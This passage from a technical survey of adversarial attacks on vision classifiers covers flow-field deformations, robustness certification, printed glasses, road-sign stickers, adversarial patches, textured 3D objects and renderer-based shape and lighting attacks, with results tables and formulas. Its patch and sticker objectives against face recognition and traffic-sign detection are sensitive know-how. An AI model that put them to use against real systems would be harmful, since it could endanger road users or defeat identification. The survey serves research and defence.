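| Network and data | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, MNIST | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| Network B, MNIST | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
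| Network C, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

Xiao and colleagues describe generating the examples against the original models and then testing the defences on "these samples", so the table almost certainly measures how well the attacks transfer from ordinary networks to defended ones. They did the same in an ImageNet example, where they altered a picture of a cinema so that an ordinary Inception v3 labelled it a missile, then gave the altered images to an adversarially trained version. That version correctly labelled the images from the two pixel attacks but still labelled the stAdv image a missile.

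An attacker with access to the defended networks might therefore do considerably better. Xiao and colleagues found this with another defence, which blurs each image by averaging 3 by 3 blocks of pixels. Blurring restored accuracy to about 50% on existing stAdv examples, but when they included the blur in the network under attack, stAdv succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

The comparison with pixel attacks is also uneven. FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack had to stay within the ℓ∞ limits used in training, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. stAdv had no limit, only a penalty, which could grow whenever the loss fell by more. Its examples can also lie far outside the ℓ∞ limits, as ADef's average change of about 0.75 on MNIST suggests. The results show that training against small pixel changes leaves a network open to deformations that people barely notice. They don't show that deformation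 is the stronger attack for a given size of change, because pixel changes and deformations have no common unit.

Alaifari and colleagues attacked defended MNIST networks directly, computing new deformations for each one:

| Network | Trained against | Success of projected gradient descent | Success of ADef |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Projected gradient descent | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| A | ADef | 100% | 54.2% |
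| B | Projected gradient descent | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| B | ADef | 100% | 45.1% |

Training against pixel changes protected both networks from ADef better than training against ADef itself did. This may be because ADef stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it produces milder training examples than an attack that uses its whole budget.

These success rates are lower than stAdv's even though the attack was direct, but ADef had to respect the 3-pixel limit and the networks were different. ADef also relies on gradients, which can mislead an attacker on MNIST networks trained in this way, so the 6.7% may overstate the protection. Alaifari and colleagues wanted tests on ImageNet before drawing a conclusion.

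### Other ways to limit a deformation

Later attacks keep the flow field but restrict it differently. *SSTA* (2023) moves pixels only within the most prominent region of the image, while *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) moves an image's colours. *ARMOR* (2026) still uses the original objective as one of several attacks on classifiers that distinguish real images from fake ones.

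*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) questions how well the smoothness penalty works. In its experiments, flow attacks tended to swap pixels within small regions instead of bending whole shapes, whatever the weight of the penalty. The paper replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the size of the flow field, which researchers can state and compare. However, a size limit alone still permits this kind of swapping.

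A smoother alternative is to move a coarse grid of control points and interpolate the displacements between them. *AutoFFS* (2026) does this in three dimensions to plan facial feminisation surgery. It deforms a patient's scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class. One of its penalties, the bending energy, depends on the second derivatives of the displacement, so it doesn't penalise stretching the scan evenly in one direction, whereas total variation would.

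The Wasserstein distance is another way to limit how much an attack changes an image. It measures how much brightness moves between pixels, multiplying each amount by the distance it travels. Moving 0.1 units of brightness by 2 pixels counts the same as moving 0.2 units by 1 pixel. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) reports that an attack with a limit of 0.1 fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on 97% of images. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%. A classifier with proven robustness to pixel changes of up to 2/255 kept an accuracy of 61%, close to its 66% on clean images. Robustness to small pixel changes carried over well in this case, perhaps because moving a little brightness often changes pixel values only slightly.

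### Proving that no small deformation works

A network that withstands one attack might still fail against a better one. Certification aims to prove that no deformation within set limits can change the prediction. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, gave the first such proofs for flow fields. They limit how far any pixel may move (δ) and how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ (γ). In their main tests, both limits apply separately to the horizontal and vertical directions.

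The method first calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take when it moves by up to δ. It then uses these ranges to bound the classifier's scores. If the correct class has the highest score throughout these bounds, the method has proved that no such deformation changes the prediction. But the method treats each pixel as independent, so the ranges include scrambled images that no smooth deformation can produce.

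Ruoss and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two input pixels, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5. The correct class leads by at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125. With δ = 0.5, x₀ can be anything from 0 to 0.25 and x₁ anything from 0.25 to 0.75. In the worst case, the guaranteed lead is

0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125

and the proof fails. This case requires the first sampling point to move 0.5 to the right and the second 0.5 to the left. If γ = 0.25, they can't move so differently. When the second moves 0.5 to the left, the first must move at least 0.25 to the left, where x₀ is at most 0.0625. The lead is then at least

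0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.125 = 0.0625

which is the worst case under the smoothness limit, so the proof succeeds.

For real networks, a program solves the same kind of problem with thousands of variables. The table shows the share of 100 test images for which the program found a proof. The networks were small and had been trained to be easy to certify.

| Data and δ | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
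|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 pixels | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| MNIST, 0.5 pixels | 50% | 69% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 pixels | 47% | 56% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 pixels | 32% | 47% | 53% |

The highest certification rates are for deformations that bend the image very little. With γ = 0.01, the displacements at the two ends of a row of 28 pixels can differ by at most 0.27 pixels, so the deformation is close to a plain shift. The displacements are also small compared with those in actual attacks, since ADef moved pixels by more than 1 pixel on average to fool ordinary MNIST networks. At δ = 0.9 and without a smoothness limit, Ruoss and colleagues could certify only 5% of MNIST images. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the most precise version of their method took over 19 minutes per image on average with γ = 0.1. They did not certify any ImageNet classifiers.

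Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, reached ImageNet with randomised smoothing. This technique deforms the image at random many times and averages the classifier's outputs. A small extra deformation hardly changes the mix of random versions, so it can't change the average much either. If the displacements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averaged prediction stays the same for every flow field whose ℓ2 norm is at most

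σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A and p_B are the average probabilities of the top two classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1.6 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.8 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 2.05 pixels. Since p_A is estimated from 100,000 random samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one.

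Alfarra and colleagues certified 90% of MNIST images and 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 2 pixels. This limit applies to the ℓ2 norm, which combines the displacements of all the pixels, so it isn't directly comparable with a limit of half a pixel. Shifting all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 pixels gives a norm of √(1,024 × 4) = 64. A norm of 2 allows one pixel to move by 2 pixels, or the whole image to shift by about 0.06 pixels. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates cover only imperceptible deformations.

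They obtained more useful guarantees by randomising a few parameters instead of every displacement. One version describes a gentle, wavy deformation with eight numbers, the lowest-frequency terms of a discrete cosine transform, which builds a pattern out of waves. Another uses six numbers to describe rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. For rotations alone, they certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images for every angle up to 10° in either direction. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work.

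## Printed pictures, patches and textured objects

An attacker usually can't give an image file to a system that takes its own pictures, so they have to put the change on paper, a sticker or an object. The camera then photographs the result from its own distance and angle, in whatever light there is.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether small pixel changes survive being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method, printed them on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light but didn't control the distance or lighting carefully. A program then straightened each photograph, cropped the individual pictures from it and passed them to Inception v3, the classifier under attack.

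The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier as files still fooled it as photographs. In each cell, the first figure is for randomly chosen images. The second is for images chosen because the classifier had labelled the original correctly and the altered file wrongly, with at least 80% confidence.

| ε, out of 255 | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
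| 16 | 87.5%, 94.9% | 59.6%, 40.0% | 27.8%, 12.5% |
| 8 | 66.7%, 85.4% | 47.9%, 35.3% | 13.7%, 11.1% |
| 4 | 53.3%, 67.6% | 47.6%, 22.5% | 9.7%, 8.1% |
| 2 | 38.9%, 50.5% | 28.3%, 19.2% | 17.9%, 6.9% |

Examples made with FGSM, the crudest attack, survived printing best. The iterative methods find subtler changes that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing disturbs. For both iterative methods, examples selected because the classifier was confidently wrong about them survived less often, probably because these methods reach high confidence through very fine adjustments. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

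Some of the altered images that were still misclassified after being printed and photographed would have been errors anyway, because the classifier also mislabelled some photographs of unaltered prints. For the selected least-likely-class images with ε = 2, it was right on 93.1% of the altered prints and 92.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attack no longer had any measurable effect. FGSM with ε = 16 was clearly still effective on random images, where accuracy was 36.4% for altered prints and 79.8% for unaltered ones.

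*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a smaller repeat of this experiment, with six images and a newer phone. Ordinary FGSM and projected gradient descent both failed because printing destroyed their changes. The attacks worked much better when they computed the loss from photographs of the printouts, often reducing accuracy to zero. Printing and photographing an image can't be differentiated directly, so these attacks used a substitute gradient for that step. Six images are too few to explain why plain FGSM did so much worse than in 2016.

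### Glasses that fool face recognition

In a 2016 attack on face recognition, Sharif and colleagues designed their changes for printing from the start. On image files, they could fool a network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, but printing and scanning such a change introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They therefore made large changes to a small area, the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the image.

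To impersonate a chosen person, the attacker looks for the colour pattern r that minimises

Σ L(f(x + r), target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where r is zero everywhere except on the frames. The sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer, so that one pair of frames works for all of them. During the search, the attack also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on a face.

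TV is the total variation, here the differences in colour between neighbouring pixels. Cameras are unlikely to capture abrupt differences accurately, so the attack favours smooth patterns. NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. For one colour p̂ it is

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|

where the product runs over a list of printable colours p. If a printer could produce only the grey values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. A pixel of 0.3 would score 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024. To get a realistic list, the team printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours.

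Three members of the team wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows and moved their heads slightly while a colleague took 30 to 50 photographs. The team tested two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Frames designed to prevent recognition worked in 80–100% of photographs, although one wearer needed a larger pair.

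Impersonation was less reliable. In four of the six attempts, the network identified the wearer as the chosen person in at least 87% of photographs, but in the other two it did so in about 16%. When the team required a minimum confidence, as a real system might, those two attempts failed completely and the success rate of another fell from 88% to 48%.

### Stickers on road signs

A road sign is harder to attack because a car sees it from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a change δ that minimises

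λ‖m·δ‖ₚ + NPS(m·δ) + the average of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m·δ)), target)

The mask m is a grid that is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else. It keeps the change off the background, which the attacker can't control. The average is over real photographs xᵢ of the sign in different conditions, along with cropped, brightened and distorted versions of them. Tᵢ moves the change in the same way as the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a photograph, the stickers are too.

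To place the mask, the team first optimised changes across the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where they have the most effect. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those areas and repeated the optimisation with an ℓ2 penalty.

They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. They also filmed some signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Each figure is the share of images classified as the target sign.

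| Change | Classifier trained on | Target | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, faint changes on a full-size poster | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | German signs, US stop signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
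| Right-turn sign, faint changes to the arrow | US signs | Stop | 73.3% | – |

These rates come from small tests on two networks the team built, one of which distinguished only 17 types of sign. Some of the attacks also succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45°, the US classifier gave the sign with black and white stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign.

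The team also cropped each photograph to the sign by hand before classifying it, a step that a car's software would have to do itself. With rougher, partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the target class 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The US classifier still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the German one in 100%, so poor cropping mostly changed which wrong label they gave.

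The same method also worked against Inception v3 on household objects. The network classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a phone from 9 of 10 positions. It classified a coffee mug with stickers as a cash machine from 10 of 14 positions, and misclassified it from the other four too.

### A patch for any scene

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers for one particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, created a single printed patch that an attacker can place beside any object. They made no attempt to hide the change. The patch p replaces everything behind it, and the attacker looks for the p that maximises

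the average of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average runs over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch can't depend on a particular background.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers together, with "toaster" as the target. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

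They attribute this to how developers train classifiers. A photograph may show several things, but only one label is correct, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. When they pasted patches into 400 random test images, the adversarial patch worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern kept much of its effectiveness.

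Brown and colleagues gave less evidence for the printed patch, which they demonstrated without reporting a success rate. On a phone app they had not used in training, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture, perhaps because they had not restricted it to printable colours. They advised readers who print the patch to keep it within 20° of upright.

### Colouring a 3D object

A patch is flat, so a camera sees little of it from the side. An attacker can avoid this problem by changing the colours across an object's whole surface. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did this to 3D models in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), without changing the models' shape.

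A 3D model has a texture, a flat image that the renderer wraps around its surface. Write x for the list of colour values in the texture. If the object's pose, the camera and the lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the whole picture is

Mx + b

M has one row for each value in the picture and one column for each value in the texture. The list b contains whatever doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background.

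For example, suppose a pixel on a turtle's shell combines two texture values, 0.4 and 0.6, with weights 0.3 and 0.5, and has a constant of 0.05. Its value is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.47

If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as this pixel gets brighter, it rises at a rate of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 as the first texture value increases and 0.5 × 2 = 1 as the second increases. When several pixels depend on the same texture value, the attack adds their contributions. In the chain rule, M is the derivative of the picture with respect to the texture, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate the renderer. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to output which part of the texture appears at each pixel, and calculated M and b from that.

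A different pose gives a different M and b. The underside of the turtle has weights of zero in a view from above, so that view gives no information about how to colour it. The attack therefore uses expectation over transformation, which averages the objective over random poses, distances, backgrounds and lighting. Each step uses 40 renderings, at least eight of them in new poses. The attacker maximises

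the average of log P(target | Mx′ + b) − λ · D

where x′ is the altered texture and D is the distance between the renderings with the original and altered textures. Measuring D on the renderings penalises the differences that a viewer would see. Athalye and colleagues calculated it in the Lab colour space, where distance roughly matches how different two colours look.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, on the Inception v3 classifier. Each model had 20 random target classes, which made 200 pairs of object and target. The tests used renderings of every object in 100 new random poses.

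| Texture | Correct class, average | Target class, average | Target class, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Altered | 1.1% | 83.4% | 21.7% |

Most pairs did very well, but a few did much worse than the average. The low accuracy on the original models also shows that some of the random poses were difficult to classify even without an attack. But the classifier almost never gave the altered objects their correct label, so an attacker who would accept any wrong class would have succeeded nearly every time.

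Athalye and colleagues then printed two of the objects with a colour 3D printer. Colours varied from one print to the next, so the team included random colour errors and camera noise in the optimisation. They photographed each object 100 times from different viewpoints.

| Object | Target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
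| Baseball | Espresso | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The classifier correctly labelled the unaltered prints every time, so the altered colours caused the errors. The photographs cover only two objects, so they show that the attack can survive 3D printing but not how often it would.

Attacks on 3D scenes still change colour more often than anything else. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 works on differentiable rendering and adversarial attacks in *RenderBender*, and found that 15 changed textures and seven changed an object's shape. They point out that covering a large object with a printed texture is expensive, so some attacks change only a small area, such as a car door.

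### How much printing weakens a patch

Many recent physical tests use object detectors, which find each object in a picture and give it a label and a confidence score. The attacker usually wants the detector to miss an object altogether.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared the same patches as digital files and as printed stickers. They tested the patches on two detectors and five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, photographed from half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. Printing removed more than three quarters of the effect, even with a professional printer that costs about $35,000.

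Biton and colleagues blame colour errors and camera noise. They found that 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its printed version, but this figure counts even the smallest difference. By the same measure, two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels. A more informative measure is the largest difference in a pixel value, which averaged 221 levels for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs. To address these errors, the team projects the patch onto the object, photographs it and adjusts it repeatedly, so that the optimisation includes the real colours and lighting. This requires a projector aimed at a stationary object.

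Restricting a patch to printable colours doesn't always weaken it. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed patches for the roofs of vehicles photographed from the air. They printed and scanned 216 colours to find out what their printer could produce, then compared a patch limited to those colours with one that used evenly spaced digital colours. In simulation, the printable patch was more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and less effective against some of the other models.

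Distance also removed detail from the patches. In their example, each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres, so a patch 2 metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. If the attacker designs it with 256 dots per side, each pixel merges a block of about seven by seven dots, and any finer pattern is lost. When the team tested printed patches, they detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It showed only that the true rate was probably below 13.3%.

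### Changing the distance and the viewing angle

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measure more fully how a printed patch performs as the camera moves. They attached patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The classifier was a vision transformer, and the attacker had full access to it. They compared the results with predictions from two methods. One pastes a distorted copy of the patch into a picture of the scene, as researchers often do. The other places the patch in a 3D reconstruction built from photographs.

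| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
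| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch was only 6 points off overall but 60 points off for close, steep views, so an accurate average can hide large errors. A steep angle alone doesn't explain the failures, because the patches did very well at angles over 45° from 1 to 3 metres away. The reconstruction was much more accurate up close but overestimated the patches' success beyond 3 metres.

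Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructed scenes to test which parts of the attack matter. Patches optimised without random transformations worked in almost no view except the original. Adding random rotations, scaling and changes of perspective helped a great deal, while adding only blur, noise and compression hardly helped. Changing the weight of the printability penalty made little difference, and smoothness helped slightly. But these tests used rendered scenes, without a printer to distort the colours, so they can't measure how much the penalty helps a printed patch.

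Other recent results are more favourable to the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for printed patches that hide people from detectors, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Such results are hard to compare because researchers choose their own test conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for unsystematic tests and isolated success stories. It proposes a standard test with life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The patches are shown on a screen, which makes the test easier to repeat but excludes the effects of printing.

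### Road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They reproduced three attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and built each on two public detectors. They then drove four popular car models past altered stop signs and speed limit signs. Because not every car recognised both kinds of sign, there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and they tested each three times.

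Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models. The tests covered only sunny afternoons and a speed of 5 miles per hour.

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if someone then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it succeeds throughout only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. Making the car detect a false sign is easier because the attack only has to work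 once. With an independent 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, it works at least once 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The car that the attacks fooled remembered signs, while the only car without this kind of memory recognised the stop sign in every test. The attacks may have transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' own software.

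## Changing an object's shape and lighting through a renderer

The attack that made a classifier mistake a printed turtle for a rifle changed only the turtle's colours. An attacker can instead keep the colours and dent the surface slightly, or move the lights. Both change the shading, because a surface looks brighter the more directly it faces the light. To choose the dents or the lights, the attacker needs to know how each of them affects every pixel, which a differentiable renderer can calculate.

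### From a vertex to a class score

Computer graphics programs usually store a shape as a mesh, which is a list of points, called vertices, and a list of triangles, or faces, that connect them. Each face has a normal, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to its surface. For a matte face of colour t, a simple renderer calculates

brightness = t · (a + Σ lₖ · max(dₖ · n, 0))

where n is the normal and a is ambient light, which reaches every surface equally. The sum runs over the lamps, each with a strength lₖ and a direction dₖ. The product dₖ · n is the cosine of the angle between the normal and the lamp. It is 1 if the face looks straight at the lamp, 0.5 at 60° and negative if the face is turned away, in which case the lamp adds nothing. The renderer then works out which face is visible at each pixel and gives the pixel that face's brightness.

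Moving a vertex tilts the faces around it, which changes their normals and so their brightness. With V for the vertices, N for the normals and I for the image, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂V = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

The classifier supplies the first factor and the renderer supplies the other two. For the lighting U, the chain is one step shorter:

∂L/∂U = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂U

Suppose a face has colour 0.8, a lamp of strength 1 shines on it at 30° from the normal, and one corner lies 0.05 units from the opposite edge. Raising that corner by 0.002 tilts the face by 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 radians, or 2.3°. At 30° the cosine changes by 0.5 per radian, so the brightness changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.016, about 4 levels out of 255. If the loss has a slope of 5 with respect to one pixel's brightness, that pixel changes the loss by 0.08. The attack adds up these contributions over all the pixels that show a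 face touching the corner.

In a finer mesh, the corner might be only 0.01 from the opposite edge. The same movement then tilts the face five times as far and changes the brightness by about 20 levels. Tiny dents in a fine mesh can therefore greatly change a picture, and researchers usually subdivide a mesh before moving its vertices.

This calculation covers shading but not outlines. When an object's edge moves, a pixel can switch abruptly from showing the object to showing the background, so the change has no useful derivative. Some renderers approximate a derivative, while others ignore the effect of moving edges.

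### Normals, light and material

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, attacked a classifier through a renderer by changing the scene's surface normals, lighting and material while keeping the camera fixed. They stored the normals as two angles for each pixel of a 448 by 448 image, about 400,000 numbers in all. The lighting was a map of how much light arrives from each direction, and the material was a set of numbers describing how the surface reflects light.

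The budget applied to the rendered image, so after each step the attack clipped any pixel value that differed from the original by more than 18 levels out of 255. Few pixels needed clipping. In attacks on ResNet-34, the average was 6.3 pixels per image when the attack changed surface normals, and even fewer when it changed lighting or material.

Zeng and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks retrained to recognise 55 kinds of object from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. They chose 233 renderings that both networks classified correctly, most with high confidence, and ran an iterative version of FGSM for up to 120 steps. Each table cell gives the untargeted success rate, then the root mean square colour change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

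| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values directly | 100%, 1.5 | 99.6%, 1.3 |
| Normals | 89.3%, 2.8 | 88.4%, 2.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6%, 6.6 | 14.2%, 7.5 |
| Material | 18.9%, 6.6 | 3.4%, 14.1 |
| Normals, lighting and material | 94.4%, 4.6 | 94.9%, 4.2 |

Success depended largely on how locally the attacker could change the image. Changing one surface normal affects little more than one pixel, so attacking the normals is nearly a pixel attack, whereas changing the lighting or material affects the whole object at once.

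Zeng and colleagues also used Blender, a graphics program that produces more realistic pictures but no gradients, so they had to estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores. They could adjust only 14 numbers, which set the light and the object's colour, position and rotation. The attack fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102 respectively. The Blender attack's low success rate may partly reflect the search method, since Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient works badly when an attacker has only a few numbers to adjust.

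The team then tried the reverse and searched for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce a successful pixel attack. For AlexNet, the re-rendered picture kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and usually went back to the correct one. Zeng and colleagues suggest using this as a defence, by reconstructing the scene from a suspicious picture and rendering it again. But an attacker who expected this defence could attack the scene properties directly, as the last row of the table shows.

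### Lighting built from simple patterns

Liu and colleagues described the lighting with spherical harmonics. These are standard patterns of light arriving from all directions, which add up to more complicated lighting much as pure tones add up to a sound. The simplest is an even glow. The next three each brighten one side and darken the opposite one, such as above and below. The attack uses 49 patterns and chooses an amount of red, green and blue for each, or 147 numbers in total. A pixel showing a matte surface of colour ρ then has the value

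ρ · Σ Uᵢ · gᵢ · Yᵢ(n)

where Uᵢ is the amount of pattern i, Yᵢ(n) is the pattern's value in the direction of the normal, and gᵢ is a fixed factor. The derivative with respect to Uᵢ is simply ρ · gᵢ · Yᵢ(n).

A matte surface blurs light because it collects it from half of all directions, and the factor gᵢ accounts for this blurring. From the coarsest group of patterns to the finest, gᵢ is 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0, −0.13, 0 and 0.05. Of the 49 patterns, the 18 in the two groups where gᵢ is zero have no effect on the picture, and the finest have hardly any. An attacker therefore can't use light to add fine noise to the object's appearance.

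Liu and colleagues changed objects' shapes by moving the vertices of meshes that had more than 10,000 vertices. Their renderer uses exact formulas to compute derivatives instead of approximating them, but it ignores changes in which surfaces are visible. It could handle more than 100,000 variables, whereas an earlier renderer, OpenDR, ran out of memory beyond 3,500. An attack usually needed fewer than ten steps and took a few seconds.

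The attack targeted a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Changing the lighting made the classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt, with 28% confidence against 21% for T-shirt. Changing the shape made it label a loggerhead turtle as an assault rifle with 87% confidence and a banana as a slug with 91%. It labeled one altered jaguar as a cat from one side and as a dog from another. The attack worked in some cases even with daylight, where the attacker could choose only the cloudiness of the sky and the two angles of the sun.

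In a larger test, Liu and colleagues limited each lighting coefficient to a change of 0.1 and each vertex to a movement of 0.002 along each axis. The lighting and shape attacks both fooled the classifier more often than random changes within the same limits. They also tested 5,000 examples built on a ResNet against other networks, and checked whether an attack computed from one or five camera views worked from other views.

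| Test | Lighting | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| Transfer to SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| Transfer to VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| Transfer to DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| Other views, attack used one view | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Other views, attack used five views | 64.2% | 3.6% |

Changes to shape and changes to lighting both fooled other networks too, but altered shapes almost never fooled a classifier when viewed from a new direction. The dents probably form a pattern of light and dark that fools the classifier only from the original direction, while a lamp tints or darkens the object as seen from every side.

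Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on such pictures helps with real photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and then photographed an orange 500 times under patterns of light from a projector. Networks with ordinary training recognised it in 4.6% of the photographs. Adding 100 images with random lighting to the training raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%. All the networks scored about 77% on the ordinary test images. This is one of the few tests in this area with a real camera, but it covers only one kind of object, so a network would also have scored higher if it had simply become more likely to label any image "orange".

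### MeshAdv

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, set out to make dents that people would hardly notice. Their attack minimises

L_adv + λ · Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

where L_adv falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, Δvᵢ is the displacement of vertex i, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring vertices. The attack has no fixed budget. Instead, it searches for a suitable weight λ in five rounds of 1,000 steps each.

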